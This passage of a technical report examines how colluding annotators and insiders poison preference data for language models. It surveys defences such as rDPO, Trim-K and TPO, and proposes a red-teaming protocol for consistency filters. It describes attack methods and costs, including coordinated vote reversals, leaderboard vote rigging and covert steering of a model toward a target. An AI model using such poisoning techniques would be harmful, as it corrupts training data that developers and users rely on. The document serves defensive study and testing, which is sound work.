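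Preference data may be too sparse for either method to work well. In the illustrative pool, two annotators share about five comparisons under random assignment. Honest annotators who are right 80% of the time would agree on three or four, so two colluders who agreed on all five would hardly stand out. Random assignment makes it harder for colluders to vote on the same comparisons, but it also leaves less evidence of collusion. If annotators choose their own work, a developer could notice unusual overlap without examining the votes, because three accounts that vote on all 100 comparisons about the medicine share at least 20 times as many comparisons as a typical pair does under random assignment.

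A sincere community, such as pharmacists, might look as suspicious as a group of colluders. The two groups can cast identical votes, so agreement rates can't tell them apart. The clustering method's result would depend on the trusted annotator. If that person was a pharmacist and the clustering had separated the pharmacists from everyone else, the method would merge the majority's votes into one. Ma and Olshevsky's method doesn't label anyone an adversary, but it gives each annotator a single skill level for all subjects, so pharmacists would get no extra weight on medicine.

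Community Notes looks for agreement between people who usually disagree. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, tested the core of its algorithm, which places each user on a scale of viewpoints based on their past ratings. In simulation, accounts with suitable rating histories spread across most of that scale and then supported the same note. Up to 10.7% of notes with below-median scores would have crossed the threshold for publication with fewer than ten extra ratings.

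Four of the seven authors work on Community Notes. The simulation left out the system's other safeguards, including one that looks for accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes in suspicious patterns. This safeguard becomes more effective as colluders reuse their accounts, so it works better against a long campaign than a single attack.

Some aggregation rules limit colluders without identifying them, but they also limit honest dissenters. Guo and Kong (2024) proved in *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts* that, under certain assumptions, the best protection against k colluders is to drop the k highest and k lowest reports and average the rest. With five votes and one possible colluder, this rule turns a 4-to-1 vote into 3 to 0, always removing the lone dissenter's vote even if that dissenter is honest.

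### Asking people to predict other people's votes

Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy published the surprisingly popular rule in 2017. Annotators vote and also predict how others will vote, and the answer that gets more votes than they predicted wins. In the nosebleed example, suppose all five annotators expect 90% of people to recommend tilting the head back. Only 80% do, so the nurse's answer gets more votes than predicted and wins. The rule can select an honest correction that most annotators reject, because people who know better often also know that most others don't.

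Colluders can exploit it easily, as some invented votes show:

| Who votes for the false answer | Its share of votes | Average prediction of that share | Answer the rule picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four honest people with a misconception | 80% | 90% | The true one |
| One colluder, when the four honest annotators expect 5% | 20% | 4% | The false one |
| Four colluders who each predict 0%, when the honest annotator expects 40% | 80% | 8% | The false one |

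The colluder in the second row also predicts 0%, but would win even with an honest prediction. Nobody expects an absurd answer to get any votes, so a single vote makes it surprisingly popular. With five voters, a simple majority would make the same mistake only if three colluded. In small groups, the rule can't distinguish a correction from an unexpected lie or a misclick. It is more useful with large crowds, where one vote barely changes the percentages, than with the few votes typical of preference data.

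Paying people according to how their reports match other people's doesn't solve this either. *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (2014) concludes that a coalition will choose whatever strategy earns its members the most, regardless of the truth. Payments can deter collusion only under further restrictions, for example on whether colluders can share money or follow different strategies. They may also fail to deter an attacker who cares more about changing the model than about the fee. *Perceptions and Truth* (2013) found that cliques could disrupt one reputation system based on reports about others, but that observations from a few trusted participants, or even a single observation by the system itself, could keep it working.

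### Identity checks, records and the cost of extra accounts

Identity checks work mainly by making extra accounts more expensive. Community Notes requires a phone number from a trusted carrier, and Selvam and colleagues estimate that such a number costs about $3 a month. At five cents of labor per rating, ten accounts could manipulate a vulnerable note for about $30.50, with $30 of that going to phone numbers. At the same prices, using the three accounts to vote on all 100 comparisons about the medicine would cost about $24. Paid annotation platforms may check people more carefully, so the real cost could be much higher.

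Attackers may not need many votes. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) simulated attacks on a public leaderboard where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. Adding hundreds of votes to a dataset of about 1.7 million was enough to improve a model's ranking.

Requiring users to log in through an email, social media or phone account would raise the attacker's costs, according to *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025). But losing anonymity might also change how honest people use the site. Selvam and colleagues similarly note that stricter checks would shut out some legitimate contributors.

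One proposed defense for X's Community Notes is to ask a random sample of users for ratings and block a note if its score among them differs too much from its overall score. If the system asked 1% of users, an attacker would need about 100 times as many accounts, raising the cost per note from about $30 to about $3,000. X has adopted a version of this, but the hundredfold increase is calculated, not measured. A developer could apply the same check to preference data by comparing the votes of annotators who chose a comparison with the votes of those who were randomly assigned it.

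Confirming that accounts belong to different people doesn't show that those people judge independently. Twenty real contractors can use the same chatbot or agree on their votes in a group chat. Checking a profession is more informative. A pharmacist's license is evidence that an unusual vote about a medicine reflects expertise, though the manufacturer could be paying the pharmacist.

Provenance records, which show who judged what and when, can help a developer tell colluders from honest annotators. Accounts that were opened on the same day and voted on the same subject within minutes of each other deserve an audit. But if annotators make the same mistakes only at the end of long shifts, the kind of strain that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect is a more likely cause than collusion.

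## Can training limit the damage without finding the colluders?

Some training methods can limit the harm from false labels without identifying who submitted them. These methods do well when their assumptions about the false labels hold, but some do worse than ordinary DPO otherwise. The assumption that false labels are random is the easiest for colluders to break.

### Correcting for random mistakes

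Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, introduced robust DPO (rDPO) for data in which every label has the same probability ε of being reversed, independently of the others. The rate must be below one half, and the developer has to know or estimate it. If L is the DPO loss on the recorded label and L′ is the loss on the opposite label, the corrected loss is

((1 − ε) · L − ε · L′) / (1 − 2ε)

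Averaged over random reversals, rDPO's loss equals the DPO loss on the true label. Suppose the model already scores the better answer one point higher in each of ten comparisons, and random noise reverses three of the labels. Under DPO, each correct label pulls the model towards the better answer with a strength of 0.27, and each reversed label pulls it away with a strength of 0.73. The total is about 0.3 in the wrong direction. With ε set to 0.3, rDPO adds 0.75 to the strength of every pull, so the total becomes 7 × 1.02 − 3 × 1.48, or about 2.7 in the right direction, the same as DPO would produce with ten correct labels.

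This works because correct labels outnumber reversed ones by a known ratio. If colluders have reversed all ten labels, there are no correct labels to offset them, and rDPO pulls the model towards the worse answers with a total strength of 14.8, compared with 7.3 for DPO. DPO's pull also fades as the model learns the labels, while rDPO's never falls below 0.75 per label. Chowdhury and colleagues point out that rDPO pulls harder than DPO in the wrong direction on a reversed label, and they rely on such labels being a minority.

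When an attack is small and narrow, rDPO makes almost no difference. Suppose colluders have reversed all 100 labels about one medicine in a dataset of 10,000, so that 1% of all labels are reversed. With ε correctly set to 0.01, the correction adds only 0.01 to each label's pull, which leaves the false labels about as strong as before.

The correction can also erase some honest disagreement. If annotators honestly split 80–20 on a type of comparison and the developer assumes that 10% of labels are reversed, rDPO fits a split of 87.5–12.5 because it treats part of the minority labels as noise.

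The method works as its theory predicts when labels are reversed at random. Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early language model, to write positive film reviews from 10,000 comparisons, and reversed each label with a probability of 40%. The average reward was 0.88 with DPO and 0.99 with rDPO, which matched DPO trained on clean labels. In theory, rDPO needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as much data as DPO does with clean labels, where ε is the probability that a label is reversed. That is about six times as much data at 30% and 25 times as much at 40%.

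### Removing the comparisons that could do the most harm

A different approach is to assume that an attacker can reverse any labels, but only up to a fixed number K. In October 2026, Yang and colleagues built a defense called Trim-K Robust-DPO on their earlier finding that, when a model's features are fixed, a reversed vote shifts DPO's gradient by a constant amount. A developer can therefore calculate in advance how much damage each reversal could do:

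impact score = β · ‖ψ(first answer) − ψ(second answer)‖

As before, ψ lists an answer's features, β is the DPO constant and the double bars denote length. A comparison between two nearly identical answers has a score close to zero, because swapping them changes little. Trim-K removes the K comparisons with the highest scores and runs DPO on the rest.

Swapping the winner and the loser only changes the sign of the difference, so the score doesn't depend on the votes. Colluders therefore gain nothing by agreeing with each other or by building up a good record. Trim-K also treats honest dissenters and colluders alike. In the earlier example, where pharmacists and colluders cast identical votes about a medicine, it would remove the same comparisons whichever group had voted.

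But a high score doesn't indicate whether a label is false. The comparisons with the most different answers can also be the most informative, and Trim-K removes them even if every vote was honest. It may keep false labels on answers that differ by a few crucial words, such as "lean forward" and "lean back", if their features are nearly the same, though the model would also learn less from those labels.

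Soft-Trim-K keeps all the comparisons but gives the K highest-scoring ones less weight. The comparison with rank r, where 1 is the highest score, gets a weight of exp(−(K + 1 − r)/τ). In most of the experiments, τ was five twelfths of K. With that setting and a K of 100, the weight is 0.09 for the top comparison, 0.29 for the 50th and 0.98 for the 100th.

### What the guarantee is worth

Yang and colleagues split the error in the gradient into two parts. The clean bias is the error from removing comparisons, which would exist even if every label were true. The surviving attack effect comes from reversed labels that Trim-K failed to remove. For N comparisons, the total error is at most

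(K·δ + S)/N + K·δ/(N − K)

where S is the sum of the removed scores and δ is the highest score that remains. The first term limits the clean bias, and the second limits the surviving attack effect.

For example, suppose there are 10,000 comparisons and K is 100. If the removed comparisons have an average score of 1.4 and the highest remaining score is 1.2, the clean bias is at most 0.026 and the surviving effect is at most 0.012, for a total of at most 0.038.

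The same reasoning applied to ordinary DPO, with no defense, gives a limit of S/N, or 0.014. The limit for Trim-K is always higher because it adds other positive terms to S/N, so it can't show that trimming helps. Trim-K may still do better if the removed comparisons resemble the rest, because the actual clean bias could then be far below its limit. In this example, the clean bias would have to be below about 0.002 for Trim-K to do better. Yang and colleagues say that their bounds don't rank the methods or predict which will work best against a particular attack.

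The guarantee also requires K to be at least the true number of reversed labels. It limits the error in the final model only if the loss curves steeply enough around its minimum, so Yang and colleagues also tested versions with a penalty for moving far from the starting weights.

### How Trim-K performed

The main experiment used 160,000 comparisons from Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset drawn from Reddit. The researchers reversed 30% of the labels and set K to the number of reversed labels. They trained only 384 weights, applied to features from a small, fixed text encoder, rather than a full language model. They then measured how far the trained model's probabilities for 100 candidate answers were from those of a model trained on the clean data.

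| Method | Random reversals | Highest-impact reversals | Targeted reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| rDPO | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Trim-K | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Soft-Trim-K with penalty | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |

The correction in rDPO was the best defense against random reversals and the worst against targeted ones, even though it had the correct reversal rate in both cases. In the targeted attack, the researchers chose reversals to push the model towards a particular set of weights, so the false labels reinforced one another.

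Trim-K worked very well against the highest-impact attack, but that attack reversed exactly the labels that Trim-K removes. Against the targeted attack, it did worse than no defense. It removed only 42% of the reversed labels, along with nearly 28,000 correct ones. This lowered the share of false labels from 30% to about 25%, but losing so many informative comparisons seems to have outweighed that gain.

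Adding the penalty to Trim-K helped against the targeted attack, but mostly by keeping the model close to where it started. After the attack, the weights from Trim-K with the penalty were 21.2 units from the clean model's, compared with 30.7 for ordinary DPO. But the starting point was itself about 20 units from the clean model, so by this measure training had brought the weights no closer to it. Besides preventing the model from learning the attacker's preferences, the penalty seems to have kept it from learning much from the honest labels.

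To test the score itself, Yang and colleagues compared the penalized version of Trim-K with one that removed the same number of comparisons at random. Trim-K did better against the highest-impact and targeted attacks. Random removal did less damage on clean data and when comparisons were reversed at random, which suggests that high-scoring comparisons are more informative than average.

### Smaller attacks and a wrong K

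Yang and colleagues repeated the targeted attack on smaller samples of 6,000 comparisons from three datasets. They measured the results on two candidate answers per prompt instead of 100, so the figures aren't comparable with those above.

| Dataset | Labels reversed | DPO | DPO with penalty | Trim-K | Trim-K with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Human Preferences | 5% | 0.015 | 0.030 | 0.018 | 0.030 |
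| | 30% | 0.110 | 0.043 | 0.126 | 0.039 |
| HH-RLHF | 5% | 0.015 | 0.039 | 0.015 | 0.039 |
| | 30% | 0.120 | 0.072 | 0.150 | 0.071 |
| UltraFeedback | 5% | 0.010 | 0.023 | 0.013 | 0.024 |
| | 30% | 0.071 | 0.032 | 0.077 | 0.030 |

Without the penalty, Trim-K never beat ordinary DPO on any of the three datasets, at these rates or at 10% and 20%. With the penalty, it was clearly better at 20% and 30%, but nearly all of the improvement came from the penalty. At 5%, the penalized methods at least doubled the deviation from the clean model. The 5% result matters more to most developers because a real attack is more likely to involve 5% of the labels than 30%.

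A developer won't usually know K. In another test, the attacker reversed 20% of the labels while the defender assumed rates from 0% to 32%. The penalized versions beat DPO at every assumed rate, including 0%, where they trim nothing. Without the penalty, a higher K generally worsened the results. On HH-RLHF, the deviation rose from 0.082 at an assumed rate of 0% to 0.110 at 32%.

The researchers also chose K by checking which value brought the model closest to the clean one on held-out data. In eight of nine runs of unpenalized Trim-K, the best choice was to remove nothing. A real developer couldn't make this check, because it requires a model trained on clean data.

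Overestimating K introduces error even if nobody attacks. When the researchers trained on the large clean dataset and assumed 30% of labels were false, Trim-K deviated from the clean model by 0.018 and Soft-Trim-K by 0.007.

In a full language model, the features change during training, so an impact score calculated at the start can become outdated. Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern with a small neural network on top of fixed features. With 30% of labels reversed, the deviation was 0.213 for DPO, 0.297 for Trim-K and 0.115 for Trim-K with the penalty. Recalculating the scores every 500 steps reduced the last figure to 0.106. The guarantee doesn't extend to such models.

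### One estimate per annotator

A developer who knows who cast each vote can limit each person's influence instead of looking for colluders. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies annotators who misreport their preferences to steer the final model. It proves that under some existing training methods, one such annotator can make the result almost arbitrarily bad by exaggerating a preference about something nobody cares about.

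Their alternative, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, has four steps:

1. It fits a separate reward function to each annotator's votes. The function is a list of weights on known features, and the fitted weights are the maximum likelihood estimate (MLE), the ones that make the votes most probable.
2. It draws a confidence region around each list, because a limited number of votes leaves some uncertainty.
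3. It takes the median across annotators for each feature, considering every combination of weights within the confidence regions.
4. It chooses the model whose reward is highest under the least favorable of those medians.

Suppose five annotators' weights on bluntness are −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3. The median is 1 and the average is 0.6. If the person at −2 reports −300 instead, the average drops to −59, but the median stays at 1. That person could move the median only by pretending to like bluntness, which would raise it further above their real weight.

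Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that an annotator can gain little by misreporting, whatever the others do. With d features and n votes per annotator, the gain shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), apart from logarithmic terms and a factor for how well the annotator's comparisons cover the features. The proof assumes that rewards are linear in the features and that a model can achieve any combination of feature values, with each feature in a fixed range. For example, developers would have to be able to make answers blunter without changing their length or politeness, which is hard with real language models.

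Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, without the box assumption, any strategyproof method (one that completely removes the incentive to misreport) achieves in the worst case at most 1/k of the best possible average satisfaction among k annotators. Such a method must either follow one fixed annotator or always choose between the same two options.

The box assumption avoids this result, but the guarantee on quality is still weak. With d features, k annotators and n votes per annotator, the loss is at most √(d/k) + k√(d/n), ignoring constants, logarithmic terms and the second term's dependence on coverage. Adding annotators reduces the first term, which comes from using a median instead of an average, but increases the second, which comes from estimating everyone's weights. If the unknown constant and the coverage factor were both 1, reducing the second term to 0.1 with 200 annotators and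 only ten features would take 40 million votes per annotator. The true loss may be far smaller, but the paper doesn't test the method on data.

### What if one person has many accounts?

The guarantee covers a single annotator who changes their reports while everyone else's stay the same, so it doesn't cover a group that acts together. Someone who splits 250 votes between five accounts also gets five estimates instead of one. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) lists resistance to strategic manipulation as an unsolved problem in systems that learn from many people's preferences.

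The median still provides some protection, because colluders need about half of the accounts to control it completely. If eight of 200 accounts all push the median upward, it moves only from the 50th to about the 52nd percentile of the honest estimates. Colluders also gain little by voting on more comparisons about a subject, because each account still contributes only one estimate per feature.

Narrow subjects are harder to protect. If annotators choose their own work, most may never judge the medicine that colluders are targeting. The developer could set those annotators' missing estimates to zero, but then the median would be zero too, and the model would learn nothing about the medicine from colluders or pharmacists. Leaving out the annotators with missing estimates would let three colluding accounts outvote the few others who remain. The theory avoids this problem by assuming that each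 annotator's comparisons cover the features well.

An honest report can still be false, because in this theory annotators report honestly if they vote for what they want the model to do. Someone who wants the model to promote a medicine and votes accordingly is honest in this sense, even if the medicine doesn't work. The theorem shows only that such a person gains little from exaggerating.

### Recovering the table of comparisons

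*CURATRON* (Nguyen, Naresh and Tulabandhula, 2024) tries to separate true preferences from false ones using the pattern that true preferences should form. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds that one answer beats another equal the difference between their scores. A table of log-odds for every pair of answers to a prompt therefore has low rank, meaning that a few lists of numbers are enough to reconstruct it. CURATRON splits the observed table into a low-rank part and a sparse part (one with few nonzero entries), which it treats as corruption. It can also fill in missing comparisons.

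The guarantee holds only if corruption affects few of each answer's comparisons. For a prompt with n answers, the limit is at most n/1,024 corrupted comparisons per answer, so the prompt needs at least 1,024 answers before the guarantee covers even one corrupted comparison. InstructGPT's annotators ranked at most nine answers at a time, and many datasets have only two per prompt.

In a simulation with 500 answers, the method recovered the ranking more accurately than three standard methods, even with widespread corruption. But Nguyen and colleagues placed the false entries at random and made them equally likely to favor either answer, which colluders wouldn't do. Suppose three answers have true scores of 2, 1 and 0, and colluders alter every comparison involving the worst answer as if its score were 3. The altered table of comparisons is as regular as the original, so nothing in it looks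 corrupt.

### Training for the worst case

Distributionally robust training minimizes the loss on the worst data within a set distance of the data the developer has. Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, apply this to three kinds of change: in the mix of user groups, in the prompts, and in the labels. For labels, they assume that an adversary can reverse up to a share ρ of the probability on each comparison. The loss becomes

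DPO loss + ρ · max(m, 0)

where m is the margin by which the model favors the recorded winner. Ordinary DPO always rewards a larger margin, but this loss is lowest at a margin of log((1 − ρ)/ρ) when ρ is below one half. For a ρ of 5%, that is about 2.9, which corresponds to 95% confidence in the winner. This stops the model from becoming extremely confident in a false label, whereas rDPO would keep pushing it further. It doesn't change which answer the model prefers, so if every label on a subject is false, the model can still learn the falsehood with 95% confidence.

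Jian and Yang tested poisoning on a language model with about a billion parameters. rDPO was the most accurate method when they reversed labels at random. When they reversed the labels with the largest margins, TPO was the most accurate at higher poisoning rates, although another method, Dr.DPO, did well at low rates. Every method became less accurate as poisoning increased.

TPO seems to lose little accuracy on clean data. In a test on a smaller model, it chose the preferred answer 86.95% of the time, compared with 86.87% for DPO. When the groups, prompts and preferences all changed, TPO scored 85.25% and DPO 82.60%.

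The table compares what each method requires:

| Method | Assumption about false labels | What the developer must know | Cost on clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| rDPO | Random, at the same rate everywhere | The rate | Overconfidence if the assumed rate is too high |
| Trim-K | Any choice of at most K labels | An upper limit on K | Loses informative comparisons; deviation of 0.018 when K was 30% |
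| Soft-Trim-K | Any choice of at most K labels | An upper limit on K and how steeply to reduce the weights | Deviation of 0.007 when K was 30% |
| Pessimistic Median of MLEs | Each annotator misreports alone | Who cast each vote, and the features that matter | Possibly large estimation errors; untested |
| CURATRON | Few false results for each answer | How regular the true table is, from many answers per prompt | Needs many more answers and votes than usual |
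| TPO | Up to a share ρ reversed on each comparison | The size of each possible change, and the user groups | Little or none in one test |

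## How should a consistency filter be red-teamed?

Red-teaming a filter means attacking it on a private copy of the data to find out how it fails. The test has to include honest corrections as well as false votes, because a filter could stop every small group of colluders by deleting everyone who disagrees with the majority.

### What existing tests leave out

Each published evaluation covers part of the question. PoisonBench, by Fu and colleagues, measures how easily models learn from poisoned comparisons, but not what a filter would have removed. Yeh and Li's PrefCleanBench compares filters, but on data with no record of which labels are wrong. Huang and colleagues judged RGPO by the quality of the trained models and planted no false votes.

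Testing whether a filter can distinguish colluders from honest dissenters requires every individual vote, the identity of each annotator, and a list of which votes are false and which are honest corrections. Huang and colleagues point out that very few public datasets have several judgements per item, so a developer will usually have to plant both kinds of vote in its own data.

### Setting up the test

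1. Make a sealed copy of the preference data. Nothing planted in it goes back into the real dataset, and nobody deploys a model trained on it.
2. Write down the attacker's powers and budget: how many accounts, how many votes each, whether they choose their comparisons, and what they know about the filter and other people's votes.
3. Pick comparisons whose better answer is certain because a reference work, a test or several experts have settled it.
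4. Plant false votes on some of them and honest corrections on others. Record every planted vote in a key that the people running the filter can't see.
5. Run the filter with its normal settings and compare what it kept with the key.
6. Train a model on the result and test its answers, both on the attacker's target and on everything else.

The best test cases for honest corrections are real ones, where a trusted audit has shown that most annotators were wrong and a few were right. If there aren't enough, the tester can simulate annotators who share a popular mistake and a few dissenters who don't. The tester then also has to decide how the dissenters vote on other subjects, which could determine whether a reliability filter trusts them.

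At least one version of the test should match the colluders and the honest dissenters in group size and kind of voting record. As the earlier pharmacist example showed, a filter that uses only votes can't treat two such groups differently. False votes and honest corrections should then pass the filter at about the same rate, and any lasting gap has to come from outside evidence.

### Four measures

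The first three measures need only the key and the filter's output:

- Survival of false votes (F) is the share of planted false votes that the filter keeps.
- Survival of honest corrections (H) is the share of planted honest corrections that it keeps.
- The contamination ratio (R) is the contamination rate after filtering divided by the rate before.
- The change in trained behavior is how much the attack alters the model's answers, on the target and elsewhere.

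If a filter reweights votes instead of deleting them, the tester adds up their weights. If it merges several votes into one label, a vote survives when its comparison stays in the dataset and the label agrees with that vote.

The contamination ratio has a simple form. If the filter keeps a share K of all votes, then

R = F / K

The ratio is above 1 when false votes survive more often than votes in general. In the earlier example with six honest evaluators and five colluders, the colluders' share rose from 45% to 56%, so R was about 1.2. In the CoEvalChain simulation by Yang and colleagues, the share rose from 50% to 83%, so R was about 1.7.

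The share can't exceed 100%, so R can't exceed 1 divided by the original contamination rate. When half the reports are false, an R of 1.7 is close to the maximum of 2, but at 4% contamination R could reach 25. The tester should also calculate R separately for the target subject. In the earlier medicine example, the three accounts supply 0.6% of all votes but 60% of the votes on the medicine.

A low ratio doesn't rule out harm. If colluders vote to get good comparisons on the target discarded, the filter may delete their votes too, and R falls to zero even though the good comparisons are lost. A test of a strict agreement rule should therefore also count the good comparisons on the target that the filter removed.

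To measure trained behavior, the tester compares two models trained on filtered data, one with the planted false votes and one without. Comparing filtered with unfiltered data when there is no attack shows the filter's own effect, which can be large, as Ghafouri and colleagues found when they removed inconsistent annotators.

Measuring average quality is a poor substitute for testing the attack's target. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, one model's helpfulness score rose by 18.3 percentage points after DPO training on partly poisoned data. A reward model's scores can be just as misleading. When Wu (2026) corrupted half of the preferences in *Aligning to Illusions*, selecting answers with the reward model worked no better than picking them at random, even though the scores it gave kept rising.

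The tester should also read answers that the model writes to new prompts, since the BenchDoor attack affected rankings much more than written answers.

### What to vary

A filter may stop one kind of attacker and miss another. For a pool of 200 annotators, a reasonable set of conditions would be:

| What to vary | Settings |
|---|---|
| Number of colluders | 3, 8, 20 and 40 |
| Assignment of comparisons | Random; free choice |
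| Concentration | One subject; the whole dataset |
| Truthful votes elsewhere | Almost none; about half; at least 80% |
| Knowledge | Nothing about the filter; its rule; its rule and other people's votes |

This gives up to 144 combinations. Running a filter takes much less compute than training a model, so the tester can calculate the three vote-based measures for every combination and train models only on the few where the filter did worst.

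Random assignment needs testing because it doesn't protect every system equally. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) simulated attacks using over 100,000 votes from LMArena, a public leaderboard where people compare answers from two unnamed models. The simulated attacker got random pairs of models, voted for a chosen model whenever it appeared, and otherwise voted for the worse of the two. False votes equal to less than 2% of the total could lift many models two or three places. Votes on pairs without the chosen model helped by lowering its rivals' scores. A reward model also generalizes from one comparison to others, so scattered false votes may do more harm than the number of captured majorities suggests.

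This attack required working out which models had written the answers. Fleisig and colleagues could identify models with downloadable weights fairly reliably, but did less well with the others. More calculation didn't always make the attack stronger. With up to 10,000 added votes, a strategy that recalculated the ranking before choosing each vote could bring any one of eight models into the top five, while the simple rule could do so for 15. A red team should therefore try simple attacks as well as optimized ones.

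### Why random reversals overstate safety

Reversing votes at random is the easiest attack to simulate, but it leaves out the coordination that makes colluders dangerous. If a tester randomly reverses 4% of the votes in the illustrative pool, about six comparisons receive three or more reversed votes, whereas eight colluders can capture 666 if they freely choose which comparisons to vote on. Random reversals also don't reinforce one another in training, and they don't simulate colluders who build up a good record before lying.

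Testing with random reversals can even lead a developer to choose the worst defense, as the earlier results for rDPO showed. WDPO, which trains for a worst-case shift in the data, had the opposite pattern. It was the worst of ten training methods under random reversals and the best under targeted ones in Yang and colleagues' tests of Trim-K.

WDPO's result shows why the test also needs a run without an attack. Its deviation from the clean model was 0.103 under the targeted attack and 0.096 without one. It was stable partly because it was not very close to the clean model even without an attack.

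### Baselines

The tester should put three alternatives through the same attacks:

- No filter, to see whether filtering helps at all.
- Random deletion of the same number of votes, to separate the benefit of choosing which votes to remove from the effect of having less data.
- The filter plus a trusted audit, to see what outside evidence adds and how many checks it takes.

If the filter removes far more votes on some subjects than on others, the random deletion should do the same. Otherwise the two datasets will differ in their mix of subjects as well as in which votes they keep.

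Random deletion can reveal how much of a filter's benefit comes from its scores. In Yang and colleagues' results for the targeted attack, adding trimming to DPO with a penalty reduced the deviation from the clean model by 0.012. Removing the same number of comparisons at random reduced it by about 0.003, so roughly a quarter of the apparent benefit did not depend on the method's scores.

### A study that tested both sides

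In *Insider Training*, Draganov, Bhongade and colleagues tested attacks and filters against each other. The study came from LASR Labs, a London AI safety research programme. It didn't involve annotators' votes, but its design is close to what a filter test needs.

The attacker was an insider who knew the defenses and wanted to make Gemma-3-12B-IT favor either turkeys or the United Kingdom. The defender knew that the official purpose of the training was to make answers shorter, but didn't know the attacker's target. An attack succeeded if the trained model preferred the target in at least 40% of 50 questions comparing it with an alternative, or named it as a favorite at least 20% of the time. Before training, these rates were about 20% and zero.

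One attack used reinforcement learning on 500 prompts. The attacker replaced some of them with prompts that invited the model to talk about the target, and used a grader that rewarded praise of it. The defender tried three filters: a language-model judge, a search for unusually frequent words, and a check for unusual meaning. A control deleted 10% of the prompts at random. The detection rates give these contamination ratios:

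| Filter | Turkeys, 25% poisoned | UK, 25% poisoned | UK, 50% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random deletion | 1.03 | 1.03 | 1.02 |
| Language-model judge | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Word frequency | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Unusual meaning | 0.39 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

The check for unusual meaning removed 68% of the poisoned prompts about turkeys and 1% of the clean ones. Turkeys are a rare subject, and the prompts about them formed a tight cluster. None of the filters reduced the contamination rate by more than 8% against the UK attacks.

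A trained model that falls below the threshold for a successful attack doesn't necessarily show that the filter reduced contamination. In the UK attack with 25% poisoned prompts, the threshold was a 40% preference for the UK. The model's preference was 14% after the language-model judge had filtered the data, 31% after the word-frequency filter and 37% after the check for unusual meaning. Random deletion also brought it down to 31%, and it can't have done so by reducing contamination. The judge had removed only 7% of the poisoned prompts, the same share as random deletion.

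Without the control, the filters would have looked effective. Draganov and colleagues can't rule out that the attacks failed because of random variation in training. Their settings list only one random seed, so the results don't show how large that variation is.

Another attack trained the model on 10,000 short answers written by a model instructed to love the target, with all explicit references to the target removed. It needed far more poison, and in the main test every answer was poisoned. The filters had no clear effect on this attack.

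The researchers also tested the filters on honest but unusual data, a clean set of harmful prompts of the kind developers use to teach models to refuse. They had tuned each filter to flag 10% of ordinary clean data, but on these prompts the check for unusual meaning flagged 13.6% and the word-frequency filter flagged 77.6%. Testing only on ordinary clean data would not have revealed this, just as testing a consistency filter without honest corrections would not reveal how it harms them.

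### How many repeats?

A filter tends to keep or remove a group of colluders' votes together, so 400 false votes from eight accounts are closer to one observation than to 400. The tester should repeat the whole attack with different accounts, a different target subject and a new assignment of comparisons. If the filter stops all 20 of 20 attacks, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. Showing at the same confidence that the rate is below 5% requires 59 attacks with no failures.

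Training runs cost more, so the tester has to decide in advance how small an effect matters. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference d between two conditions, at the usual 5% significance level, each condition needs about

16 × (s/d)²

runs, where s is the standard deviation between runs. If results vary by 4 percentage points from run to run and a 5-point change matters, that is about ten runs per condition. Giving both conditions the same starting weights and data order can reduce the number a lot. Yang and colleagues did this in ten paired trials under random reversals and could detect a difference of 0.0038 between trimming and random deletion, because it varied by only about 0.0005 from trial to trial.

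A red-team test should repeat the assignment of annotators as well as the training, because both affect the result. In one of Liu and colleagues' tests of feedback gerrymandering, steering the assignments to get more "unsafe" votes appeared to lower the share of answers the model flagged by 5.5 percentage points compared with two random assignments, but raised it by 6.1 points compared with six others. Nearly all of the difference between these two results came from the choice of random assignments.

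### Setting the pass mark

The developer should write down the pass mark before seeing any results, since it is easy to choose one afterwards that a favored filter meets. The mark should apply to the test condition where the filter performs worst, because an attacker will look for that condition and an average would hide it.

To choose the limit for false votes, a tester can plant 10, 30 and 100 false labels about one subject, train a model on each version of the data without a filter, and find the smallest number that noticeably changes the model's answers. The filter then has to let through clearly fewer than that.

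The pass mark should set a maximum survival rate for false votes and a minimum for honest corrections, because a filter could meet the first limit by deleting everything and the second by deleting nothing. When colluders and dissenters have matching voting records, a filter that uses only votes can't tell them apart, so it can't let through at most 10% of false votes while keeping at least 80% of honest corrections. To pass that version of the test, the filter also needs a trusted audit or other outside evidence.

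### A filter that improves quality and fails

In this invented example, the pool has 100 subjects with 100 comparisons each, and every comparison gets five votes. Eight colluders choose which comparisons they label. They cast four false votes on each comparison about a medicine and vote like everyone else on other subjects. The fifth vote on the medicine is always honest and correct. On each first-aid comparison, four honest annotators share a misconception and the fifth honestly votes for the correct answer. On everything else, annotators are right 80% of the time and err independently.

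The filter keeps a comparison if at least four of the five votes agree, and drops any dissenting vote. In the version with an audit, experts check six of the remaining comparisons on each subject. If most of the six are wrong, they check the whole subject, remove the wrong votes and restore the correct ones the filter dropped.

| Invented results | No filter | Random deletion | Filter | Filter plus audit | Pass mark |
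|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes that are right | 79% | 79% | 97% | 99% | None |
| Wins against the current model on general prompts | 50% | 49% | 56% | 57% | At least 50% |
| False votes that survive | 100% | 66% | 100% | 0% | At most 10% |
| Honest corrections that survive | 100% | 66% | 0% | 100% | At least 80% |
| Contamination ratio | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0 | At most 0.5 |
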